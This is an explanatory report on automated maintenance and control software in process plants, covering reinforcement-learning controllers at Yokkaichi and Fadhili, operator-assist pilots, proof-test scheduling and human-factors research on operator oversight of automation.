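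Their valve example includes the risk that remains after a repair, which simple cost comparisons often omit. A degraded valve has a 1 percent chance of failing in the next month if left alone and a 0.1 percent chance after repair. Repairs can be much less complete. In the simulated condenser that Ifeanyi and Coble used, one kind of repair removed only 70 percent of the deposits, and fouling then resumed. A program that recorded every finished job as a full repair would base its next estimate on the wrong equipment condition.

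### Missed failures and false calls

These decision programs ran on simulated plants, so the results do not show how often they would miss failures or raise false alerts in service. Even when both rates are low, most alerts can be false. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 motors, of which 10 will fail this month. A program that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy motors produces about 59 alerts, of which about 50 are false.

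At the pump's prices, repairing all 59 flagged motors and missing one failure would cost about 2.3 million dollars, compared with 5 million for ten failures. Although the program saves money, technicians find nothing wrong with five out of six flagged motors and may start to ignore the program. Inspecting each flagged motor before repairing it, at 3,000 dollars per inspection, would reduce the total to about 950,000 dollars if the inspections were accurate.

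A company that makes a repair after every alert will not learn how often the alerts are false unless technicians record the condition they found each part in. If they write only "bearing replaced", a needless repair looks the same in the records as a prevented failure. Missed failures are easier to count on a pump that runs all day, because the pump stops when it fails.

### Why safety equipment needs a separate rule

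A shutdown valve may stand open for years without moving. If it jams, production continues as normal, so nobody notices until the plant needs the valve or someone tests it. The test that looks for such hidden failures is a proof test. If failures occur at a constant rate, a failure happens on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. For a single device,

average probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

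Equipment that has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours) has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If the same equipment is tested every three years, the average rises to about 0.013, which is only SIL 1.

The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure and technicians repair what they find. If a yearly test finds only 80 percent of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the device after 15 years, the average is about 0.017, which is worse than with a perfect test every three years. At Texas City, technicians had tested the blowdown drum's alarm in a way that could not reveal its damaged float.

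A program that minimises expected cost would postpone these tests almost every time. For the pressurised drum from the first section, with the same figures for its other layers, testing the trip every three years instead of every year raises the frequency of a burst from about 0.44 to 1.3 per million years. If a burst costs 100 million dollars, the expected loss rises by about 88 dollars a year, which is less than the cost of almost any test.

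For safety equipment, the test interval should be a limit that the program may not exceed, whatever the savings, even when the test appears to cost more than it is worth. The people near the drum bear much of the risk and receive none of the savings, which is why companies and regulators set a target frequency separately from the maintenance budget. The 88-dollar figure is also correct only if every other layer is as reliable as stated.

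The two research groups have partly done this. For responses to an accident, Golay and colleagues also calculated the probability of system failure separately from the reward, and they planned to combine the two measures. Grabaskas and colleagues point out that their optimisation does not itself limit actions on safety grounds, so they pass the strategy it chooses to a probabilistic risk assessment. This model calculates how often each accident sequence would occur and how large a radiation dose it would cause off site. It covers present faults and the repairs and outages planned for the coming period, and compares the results with the limits used in licensing.

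This risk assessment serves as a validator, a check separate from the software that proposes an action, but it uses the same condition estimates as the optimisation. If PRO-AID wrongly reports that a standby pump is healthy, the program may postpone the pump's repair and the risk assessment may approve the delay. Proof-test results and inspections would give the validator evidence that does not depend on PRO-AID's diagnosis.

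### How postponed tests add up

Because the failure probabilities of the layers multiply, several small delays can have a large combined effect. Suppose that the drum should burst no more than once in a million years, and that postponing the test of any one layer doubles its failure probability:

| Postponed tests | Bursts per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Alarm only | 0.88 |
| Trip only | 0.88 |
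| Relief valve only | 0.88 |
| Any two | 1.75 |
| All three | 3.5 |

Each delay meets the target on its own, so three supervisors who each approve one could all believe that the drum is safe, even though the three delays together exceed the target by a factor of three and a half. The condition of ordinary equipment also matters, because a poorly maintained control loop fails more often and places more demands on every protection layer.

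Repeated delays of the same job are also easy to miss. If a plant postpones a yearly test four times, by six months each time, the interval becomes three years. Maintenance software can make this worse by replacing the old due date with the new one, which removes the job from the overdue list. The software should keep the original date and recalculate the combined risk before anyone approves another delay.

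### Which decisions need approval

The consequences of a wrong decision, and how soon someone would notice it, are a better guide to automation than the complexity of the calculation:

| Decision | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Order a spare part, request an inspection or take an extra reading | the software acts and informs the maintenance team |
| Reduce load within limits that engineers have already approved | the software acts, and the operator sees the change and can veto it |
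| Postpone the repair of ordinary equipment | a maintenance planner approves, after checking which accident sequences its failure could start |
| Stop equipment for repair | the operator approves, because the work may remove a spare pump or disturb the process |
| Postpone a proof test, or leave a protection layer faulty or bypassed | someone responsible for safety and independent of the production schedule approves; the software may not |

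Bringing a proof test forward also needs the operator's approval if the test takes the protection layer out of service. A diagnosis that safety equipment is healthy should not automatically extend the equipment's test interval, since the hidden failures that the test is meant to reveal may produce no symptoms.

For meaningful oversight, a request to delay maintenance should include the original due date, every other open delay on the same accident sequence, the combined risk, and what will protect the plant in the meantime. It should also include an expiry date and specify whether the plant will reduce load or shut down if the work is not done by then. The Texas City supervisors who put off repairs and alarm checks had the authority but lacked the time. An approval screen would have helped them only if it also gave them an acceptable way to refuse.

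## Learned controllers in working plants: Yokogawa in Japan and Saudi Arabia

Learned software has been moving two valves on a working distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022, whereas the maintenance programs from MIT and Argonne chose their actions in simulated plants. Yokogawa, a Japanese company that makes plant control systems, developed the software with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and in 2025 announced a larger installation at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The software in both plants learned how to act through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results.

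### Learning by trial in a simulator

Reinforcement learning uses states, actions and rewards, like the Markov decision process in the previous section. Here the state consists of readings such as levels, temperatures and flows, and an action might be adjusting a valve. The software searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that yields the most reward over time. It estimates the value of each action from many trials, so unlike the maintenance programs, it does not need to be given the probability that each action will lead to each new state.

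The first trials are often random, which would be dangerous on a real column, so engineers run them in a simulator. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists among the method's advantages that the finished policy needs little computing power, whereas model predictive control computes a new plan at every step.

Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, considers the design of the reward the key to the method, as Yokogawa (2023) reported in a joint announcement with the plant's owner. Suppose, as an illustration, that engineers want a steady liquid level and low steam use and choose

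reward = −(level error)² − w × steam

where w is the weight they give to steam. One policy keeps the level within 2 percentage points of its target and uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour. Another lets the level drift by 4 points and uses 6 tonnes. If w is 1, the rewards are −14 and −22, and the steadier policy wins. If w is 4, they are −44 and −40, and the software learns to let the level drift.

### Small steps, stored examples and separate choices

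Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), comes from robotics. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) describes the version without the "factorial" part, which Cui used to make a robot hand unscrew a bottle cap.

Dynamic policy programming limits how much the policy changes after each round of trials. In simplified form,

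new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

where η is a small positive number. Suppose that in some state the program holds a valve still half the time and opens it slightly the other half, and that the latest trials give these actions values of 0 and 10. Many older methods would switch to opening the valve every time. With η at 0.1, the probability of opening it rises to 73 percent, and to 88 percent if the next round gives the same values. If the first estimate was a fluke, later trials can still correct it. Gradual changes also keep new trials close to earlier ones, so the program needs fewer of them.

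The kernel is a formula for similarity. No program can store a value for every possible combination of state and action, so this one keeps selected examples from its trials and estimates new cases from them:

estimated value = weight₁ × similarity to example 1 + weight₂ × similarity to example 2 + …

The kernel version adds an example only if the stored ones represent it poorly. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, it needed fewer than 200 terms, while a regular grid with nine points per joint would have required about 1.24 million.

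The factorial part deals with the large number of possible actions. If each of 20 valves can make five different moves, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Cui faced the same number with a 20-joint arm and avoided it by moving one joint at a time, which is impractical in a plant where several valves have to move together. The factorial version makes a separate choice for each valve or group of valves, so there are only 100 options to evaluate. However, choices that are sensible separately can conflict, for example if two valves both correct the same low level and together overshoot. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tested a closely related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant. Two valves, as at Yokkaichi, would have only 25 combinations, so the factorial part matters much less there.

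Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) reports that learning takes only 30 trials. But Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, told the magazine that a deployment takes up to one or two years, mostly because of testing and validation. Researchers also spend much of the set-up time adjusting the algorithm's parameters by trial and error, according to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*. Yokogawa warns on its product page that training does not guarantee the best control model and that performance depends on the equipment and the data.

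### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The chemical company JSR owned the plant during the first test, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. Rain or snow could quickly upset this balance. Plant staff had tried to automate the task with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust setpoints, but neither worked well enough. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

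The project began in August 2020 with a Japanese government subsidy. Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the software on it and compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Before the software moved the valves directly, operators spent six months reviewing each recommendation and entering the ones they accepted into the control system themselves.

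The first continuous test lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that nobody took over manually during the test and that all the product met its specification. In 2022 Yokogawa had written, less definitely, that "basically, no human intervention was required".

The safeguards included fixed limits on what the software could do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, and a planned response to a malfunction. Operators could also stop the software. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned him several times during the test to ask whether they could stop it. They were nervous because the software moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who has to phone for permission does not have full authority to intervene,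 and in a fast upset the call could take too long.

During the six-month review, the operators acted on the software's advice. Now the software moves the valves without operators approving each move, though they can switch it off. If they do, they must go back to adjusting the valves by hand, because conventional control never worked for this task. The fallback depends on a manual skill that they now practise less (see the next section).

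ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. In 2026 Sakura said that the software had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored the article that reports this, but Sakura works for the plant's owner, which bears the consequences of how the software performs. Four years of use is good evidence that the software can handle ordinary variation in this column. A later section discusses how much such a record can show about rare failures.

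One of the robustness claims is hard to assess without a record of which version of the model ran when. In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model would have worked but engineers replaced it anyway.

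### Acid gas removal at Fadhili

Natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. An acid gas removal unit washes the gas with an amine solution that absorbs both, then heats the solution with steam to drive them off so the solution can be reused. Circulating more solution and adding more steam generally cleans the gas better but uses more energy.

Several coordinated FKDPP agents control this unit at the Saudi oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Each agent is a learned controller for part of the process. Yokogawa (2025) says it trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability and then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the unit's core process. The agents work through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's plant control system, and rely on the plant's existing safety functions. The plant's interlocks stayed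 fully intact, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*.

Yokogawa reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use, and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* later repeated these figures and described the evaluation as still unfinished. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement praised the project but gave no numbers.

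| Result | Who measured it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi: 40% less steam and CO₂ | ENEOS Materials, according to Yokogawa's consultant | steam previously used to hold the liquid level under manual control |
| Yokkaichi: 35 days without manual takeover | ENEOS Materials, according to its manager | none needed |
| Fadhili: 10 to 15% less amine and steam | unpublished; Yokogawa announced it | unpublished |
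| Fadhili: about 5% less power | unpublished; Yokogawa announced it | unpublished |

The 40 percent saving at Yokkaichi applies only to the steam used to hold the level. If that steam was a quarter of the column's total, for example, the saving would cut the total by 10 percent. The comparison was also with operators working by hand, so a plant with good automatic control cannot use the figure to predict its own saving.

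In the Fadhili figures, "amine usage" could mean the amount circulating or the amount lost and replaced. If the plant treated 10 percent less gas during the measurement period, steam use could have fallen by a similar amount without any improvement in control. A useful comparison would give steam and amine per unit of gas treated, at similar temperatures and acid gas content, and confirm that the treated gas was equally clean.

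### The missing operating record

The published accounts report a "significant decrease" in operator interventions at Fadhili but give no count, and they give none for Yokkaichi after the first 35 days. They also do not report how often either plant returned to conventional control, how often the fixed limits blocked an action, or whether trips and alarms became more or less frequent. An operator deciding whether to trust the software would want these numbers, and both plants' control systems probably record most of them.

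The published evidence also does not show how the software behaves during faults. Engineers at Yokkaichi checked what it would have done during past problems, but Yokogawa did not publish the results. A frozen level transmitter would be an especially important test, because the software's main task is to hold the level. At Texas City, the displayed level fell while the tower filled. A controller rewarded for holding the displayed level would have tried to keep even more liquid in the tower.

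### Conditions absent from training

Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent". Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* omits that qualification. Engineer Live goes further, reporting that the agents can adapt to scenarios their training did not explicitly include.

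The kernel shows why the qualification matters. A common formula, which Cui also used, is

similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ width²)

where the distance measures how much two cases differ and engineers choose the width. At half a width from a stored example, the similarity is 0.78, at one width it is 0.37, and at three widths it is about 0.0001. Between stored examples, the software blends the values of its neighbours, which often works well. Far from all of them, every estimated value approaches zero, so the software has almost no basis for preferring one action to another. Yokogawa may use a different kernel in its plants, but it would still have to show how the software behaves far from its training data.

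At Yokkaichi, the software coped with a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feedstock, but these conditions were not necessarily new to it. Gopalakrishnan said that the outside temperature was one of the software's inputs, so the engineers must have expected it to vary. None of the accounts describes the software continuing to learn while it ran the plant, and when the engineers wanted better performance, they built a new version.

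A direct test would be to train the software without a particular condition, such as the sudden loss of half the waste heat, and then measure how it handles that condition in the simulator. Start-ups also need separate evidence, because Yokogawa's published results concern a column that was already running. According to *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025), plants have long relied on a few expert operators for start-ups and changes of product grade, and many of these experts are retiring.

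### What the interlocks cover

Leaving the interlocks in place is sensible, but "interlock" can mean different things. In its 2022 account, Yokogawa defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents start-up unless certain conditions are met, and lists safety instrumented systems and emergency shutoff devices separately. A reader told only that the interlocks are intact therefore cannot know which trips protect the plant or whether those trips have their own sensors.

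If the learned controller pushes the level or pressure past a trip limit, a working trip with its own sensor and valve will stop it, whatever caused the mistake. The trip does not prevent poor operation inside the limits, such as wasted steam, impure product or a level that keeps swinging. Other checks have to catch these problems, and the fixed limits at Yokkaichi may catch some. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) stresses the importance of building safety constraints into the learned controller itself, but Yokogawa has published no guarantee like the reference governor's.

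A trip also cannot stop a learned controller from triggering it more often. If the controller drove the pressure in the first section's drum towards the limit once a year instead of once in ten years, the drum would burst ten times as often, even with every alarm, trip and relief valve working as before. Each extra trip would also require a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. But a controller that makes fewer mistakes than tired operators would reduce the number of trips. Counting trips before and after installation would help show which effect is larger.

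The IEC 61511 cap on credit for ordinary control also applies here. If the learned controller causes the problem, the fixed limits and an alarm in the same control system could not both count as protection layers.

A plant that circulates less amine and uses less steam may have less reserve when the incoming gas suddenly becomes more acidic, which may leave operators less time to respond. Before accepting lower rates, engineers should check how long the treated gas would stay within its limits after such a change, and whether an operator could respond in that time.

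## Operators supervising software: control rooms and experiments

At Yokkaichi, operators first reviewed every recommendation and later supervised a controller that moved the valves itself. Plants in Texas, Germany, Belgium and Abu Dhabi have given operators other roles, from acting on a forecast to overseeing software that responds to upsets, but at all of these plants someone has to notice when the software is wrong.

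### Port Arthur: acting on a forecast

The delayed coking unit at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter oils and solid coke. Power fluctuations disturbed the unit's steam supply. When the steam pressure dipped, a steam-driven compressor could trip and shut the unit down. Operators didn't have enough time to prevent this by cutting off less important equipment.

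Honeywell (2025) reported that its Experion Operations Assistant forecast five events at the unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. According to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), these were dips in steam pressure, and the operators cut the load themselves.

The average warning time was within the refinery's target of 10 to 15 minutes, but the team now wants 15 to 25. An average also doesn't show how short the shortest warnings were. For example, warnings of 20, 18, 12, 6 and 4 minutes would average 12, but the last two might be too short to use. Across pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the average was only 5 to 10 minutes, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026).

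None of these accounts gives the number of missed dips or false forecasts. Even if the five dips were the only ones that occurred, the software's true detection rate could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The refinery tested another forecast, for blasting coke out of the feed coils with steam, on a single event.

### Evonik: reviewing recommended settings

The German company Evonik uses distillation to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules. Operators of distillation columns often keep the product well above the required purity, which uses extra steam. Evonik's engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained a fast model on the results. A dashboard uses this model and current readings to recommend settings within seconds. Evonik explained in November 2026 that the operator makes the final decision.

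Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6 percent after Evonik introduced the dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Evonik's article gives about the same figure for specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. This is the more useful measure, for the same reason as at Fadhili. Both figures compare steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so changes in feedstock or weather could account for part of the saving.

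The accounts omit what share of the recommendations operators rejected and whether the rejections were right, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the operators' review contributes. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the plant's control system, which could remove the review.

### Borouge: a completed trial

Borouge, a plastics producer, announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations with Honeywell at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the trial took place in live production. It says the trial indicated that autonomous operations could raise efficiency by up to 20 percent and cut downtime by 20 percent, but neither figure is a gain measured over a period of normal operation.

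In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, and claimed that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, Honeywell described the Ruwais work as a proof of concept and said that Borouge International, the enlarged company, would assess whether to extend it. In November, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) still described the trial as progress toward an AI-driven control room. The AI-enabled optimiser that Borouge International runs on three ethane crackers in the United Arab Emirates is a separate system.

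The announcements do not specify what operators at Ruwais could override. For the product in general, Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026) quotes a Honeywell director as saying that users can pause the software, review its plan and decide whether to let it act. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the first release can guide operators through a response or carry out "approved actions" autonomously.

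"Approved" could mean that an operator approves each action as it arises, or that a plant's engineers approve a type of response months in advance. Honeywell requires advance approval in either case, since process experts verify every response before operators can use it, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). A plant that buys the product must still decide, for each action, whether the operator must also agree at the time.

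The question matters most when software automatically replaces a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, a function Control Global describes. For the drum in the first section, the software could replace the frozen 9.8 bar reading with a better estimate. But if the pressure were really rising and the software misclassified the rise as drift, it would replace a true reading with a false one, and an alarm that used the calculated value would not sound. The operator should see both values, and the alarm should keep using the original reading or a separate sensor. Honeywell says that by default its Experion software has no access to the safety controller, so such an error should not affect the trip.

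| | Port Arthur | Evonik | Borouge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's task | forecasts a disturbance | recommends settings | responds to abnormal situations |
| Operator's task | chooses a response and carries it out | accepts or rejects the settings | unpublished for the site |
| Status | pilot | in use at two sites | completed trial |
| Published result | five forecasts, 12 minutes' average warning | about 6% less steam | estimates of potential gains |

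### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate tasks partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to check that the automation works and take over when it does not.

Automation makes the operator worse at taking over. Manual skill and the knowledge needed for diagnosis both fade without use, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had been manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled processes by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get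 a feel for the process. By that measure, a 12-minute warning is short for an operator who has been attending to something else.

Checking the automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly plugs, for example, the controller opens a valve further, and the flow stays normal until the valve is fully open. If software takes more factors into account than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable.

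Honeywell offers its software partly to make up for the retirement of experienced staff. At Port Arthur, the aim is to give people two years into their careers the insight of 20-year veterans, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025). This may work well for situations that the veterans have met and described. Bainbridge was concerned about the others, in which a new operator would have neither the software's help nor a veteran's experience.

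Bainbridge's argument does not show that automation makes plants less safe overall. If software handles 95 of 100 upsets better than people would, and operators handle the other five somewhat worse, the plant may still have fewer accidents. She also had no experimental measurements of how large the losses were, which later researchers tried to supply.

### Experiments with automated aids

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Technical University of Berlin used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants supervise oxygen, pressure, temperature and other quantities, and have to diagnose and manage faults while doing smaller side tasks. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, which participants can check by opening other displays. The software records which displays they open, so researchers can measure how thoroughly participants checked the diagnosis without asking them.

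In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared working without an aid to working with one of three aids. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another also recommended actions, and the most automated one also carried them out. All three improved performance and reduced reported workload, by amounts that depended on how much the aid did. When the researchers removed the aids, the group that had used the most automated one had problems with manual performance. But participants accepted wrong diagnoses with all three aids, so leaving the action to a person did not prevent this error.

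A second experiment in the same paper found that these errors had different causes. Some participants did not open all the displays they needed. Others saw readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them, and others looked at such readings without taking them in. Putting the right reading on the screen would help only the first group.

In an earlier AutoCAMS experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of the 24 participants to failures of the aid during training (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008). These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least.

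Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested people using an automated decision aid during the day and again at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, participants were more careful with the aid's advice, but they did worse on their secondary tasks and were more likely to perform poorly when the aid was gone. A tired operator at a real plant also has secondary tasks, some of which may matter for safety.

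Workload helps explain why people miss failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and roughly four-fifths when its reliability varied. The difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task.

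### Where the costs begin

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked the systems in them by degree of automation, which rises as software moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. It also made people worse at dealing with failures and less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the software moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

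Two of the deployments fall on opposite sides of that boundary. At Port Arthur, the operator receives a forecast and chooses a response, whereas Evonik's dashboard selects settings for the operator to approve. The table of four arrangements in the first section classes both as advice. The meta-analysis gives a reason to treat them differently, and to test how well Evonik's operators would find good settings without the dashboard.

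Researchers disagree about whether the result applies to professional operators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reported no such trade-offs among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Professionals work in teams, know their plant and have procedures for failures, so they might well compensate for problems that the students in many laboratory studies could not. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

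Expertise alone is unlikely to stop operators from failing to check automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found the same failures among experts and beginners. The size of a laboratory effect may not hold in a refinery, but a company that expects its operators to check more reliably than the people studied should demonstrate this on its own simulator.

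### When one alert in twelve is real

Forecasts of rare upsets have the same weakness as the maintenance alerts for motors: most of them can be false. Suppose that software makes a forecast every minute, and one minute in 1,000 precedes an upset. It catches 90 percent of these and gives a false alert in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 minutes,

real alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

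share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent.

The operator gets about eight alerts in a 12-hour shift, and on average about one in twelve is real. Changing the figures shows what would help:

| Change to the example | Alerts that are real | Upsets missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 10% |
| Software catches 99% of upsets | 9% | 1% |
| False-alert rate falls to 0.1% | 47% | 10% |
| Only one minute in 10,000 precedes an upset | 0.9% | 10% |
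| A second, independent check confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 45% | 19% |

Reducing false alerts greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while catching more upsets barely changes it. But reducing false alerts usually means missing more upsets or warning later. The longer warnings wanted at Port Arthur would make false alerts harder to reduce, since a forecast 25 minutes ahead is normally less certain than one 12 minutes ahead. The same software also looks worse at a better plant, because upsets are rarer there and a smaller share of its alerts are real.

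Responding to an alert can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. Honeywell puts the cost of an unplanned outage at more than 2 million dollars. If 8 percent of alerts are real and a response always prevents the outage, each response saves about 165,000 dollars on average, so any precaution that costs less is worth taking at every alert.

People may not respond that way. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Operators who did the same with the software in the example would act on about seven of the 90 real alerts.

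Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 collision warnings in American air traffic control, 45 percent of which were false. It found no sign that the false warnings led controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the warning came, because they could see the aircraft on their own displays. The rate of false alerts was much lower than 92 percent, but the finding suggests that operators cope better when they can judge the situation for themselves.

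### Do the proposed remedies work?

An explanation of a program's answer helps if it makes a mistake easier to find. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a program's help. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Neither team tested plant operators, but the results suggest that a mass balance an operator can recalculate would be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the software is confident.

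Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A control room could use this method for a sample of slow decisions, such as Evonik's settings, but it would be a poor choice when steam pressure is about to drop.

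Manual practice has to include diagnosis. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, an hour a month of moving valves by hand would not prepare an operator to recognise a frozen transmitter.

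**Adaptive automation** shifts tasks between people and software as conditions change. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated monitoring task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a flight simulation. Those participants later detected significantly more automation failures than participants who had never taken the task back. A plant could return tasks to operators in calm periods, with a defined way to go back to automatic control. By contrast, software that hands back control during an upset it can no longer handle gives the operator the task at the worst time.

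**Alarm-rate limits** reduce overload but do not make alerts more accurate. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports that a project with the vendor Emerson cut alarms at the Romanian refinery from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. Emerson compared the result with an industry guideline of at most one alarm every ten minutes per operator. That is about 4,300 a month per operator, so 50,000 would meet the guideline if spread evenly over about 12 operators. The article gives no measurements of how well operators responded before and after the change. In the forecasting example, eight alerts a shift would easily meet the guideline, even though eleven in twelve are false.

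**Staged authority** gives software more control as evidence accumulates. Evonik and Imubit (2026) began this way at a plant in Singapore, where the software only advises and any further step depends on a review. The best example among the deployments is Yokkaichi, with its six months of reviewed recommendations. If the software there recommended a change every 15 minutes, as often as operators had made one, the operators would have seen about 17,500 recommendations. That many would test ordinary operation well, but the six months may have included few upsets or none.

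If operators accept 99 percent of recommendations during the advice stage, the software may be nearly always right, or the operators may have stopped checking. Engineers can find out which by recording what operators would choose before they see the advice, and by inserting wrong recommendations during simulator sessions. The software should get more authority only if operators catch the wrong recommendations, or if the plant no longer relies on them to do so.

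### What meaningful oversight requires

The warning time must cover noticing the alert, checking it, choosing a response, acting and waiting for the plant to react. If these take 11 minutes, an average warning of 12 minutes is not enough, because many warnings will be shorter. The company should plan for the shortest warning it can rely on, as it would for an alarm. It must also allow for false alerts. Eight false alerts a shift at ten minutes each take 80 minutes per unit, so an operator supervising four such units would spend more than five hours of a 12-hour shift on them. Honeywell presents a wider scope of responsibility for each operator as a benefit of its software, but that wider scope may leave too little time for oversight.

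To check the software, operators need at least one measurement that it neither uses nor can replace, just as an alarm needs its own source of information. The display should show what the software relied on and what it changed, as it should for a diagnosis or a blocked command. It should also show whether current conditions are outside those in which engineers tested the software.

Skill means being able to diagnose the plant without the software and to recognise when the software is wrong. Operators should practise both on a simulator, with some failures they have not been told to expect. New staff should do this before they rely on the software, because they have no earlier manual experience to fall back on.

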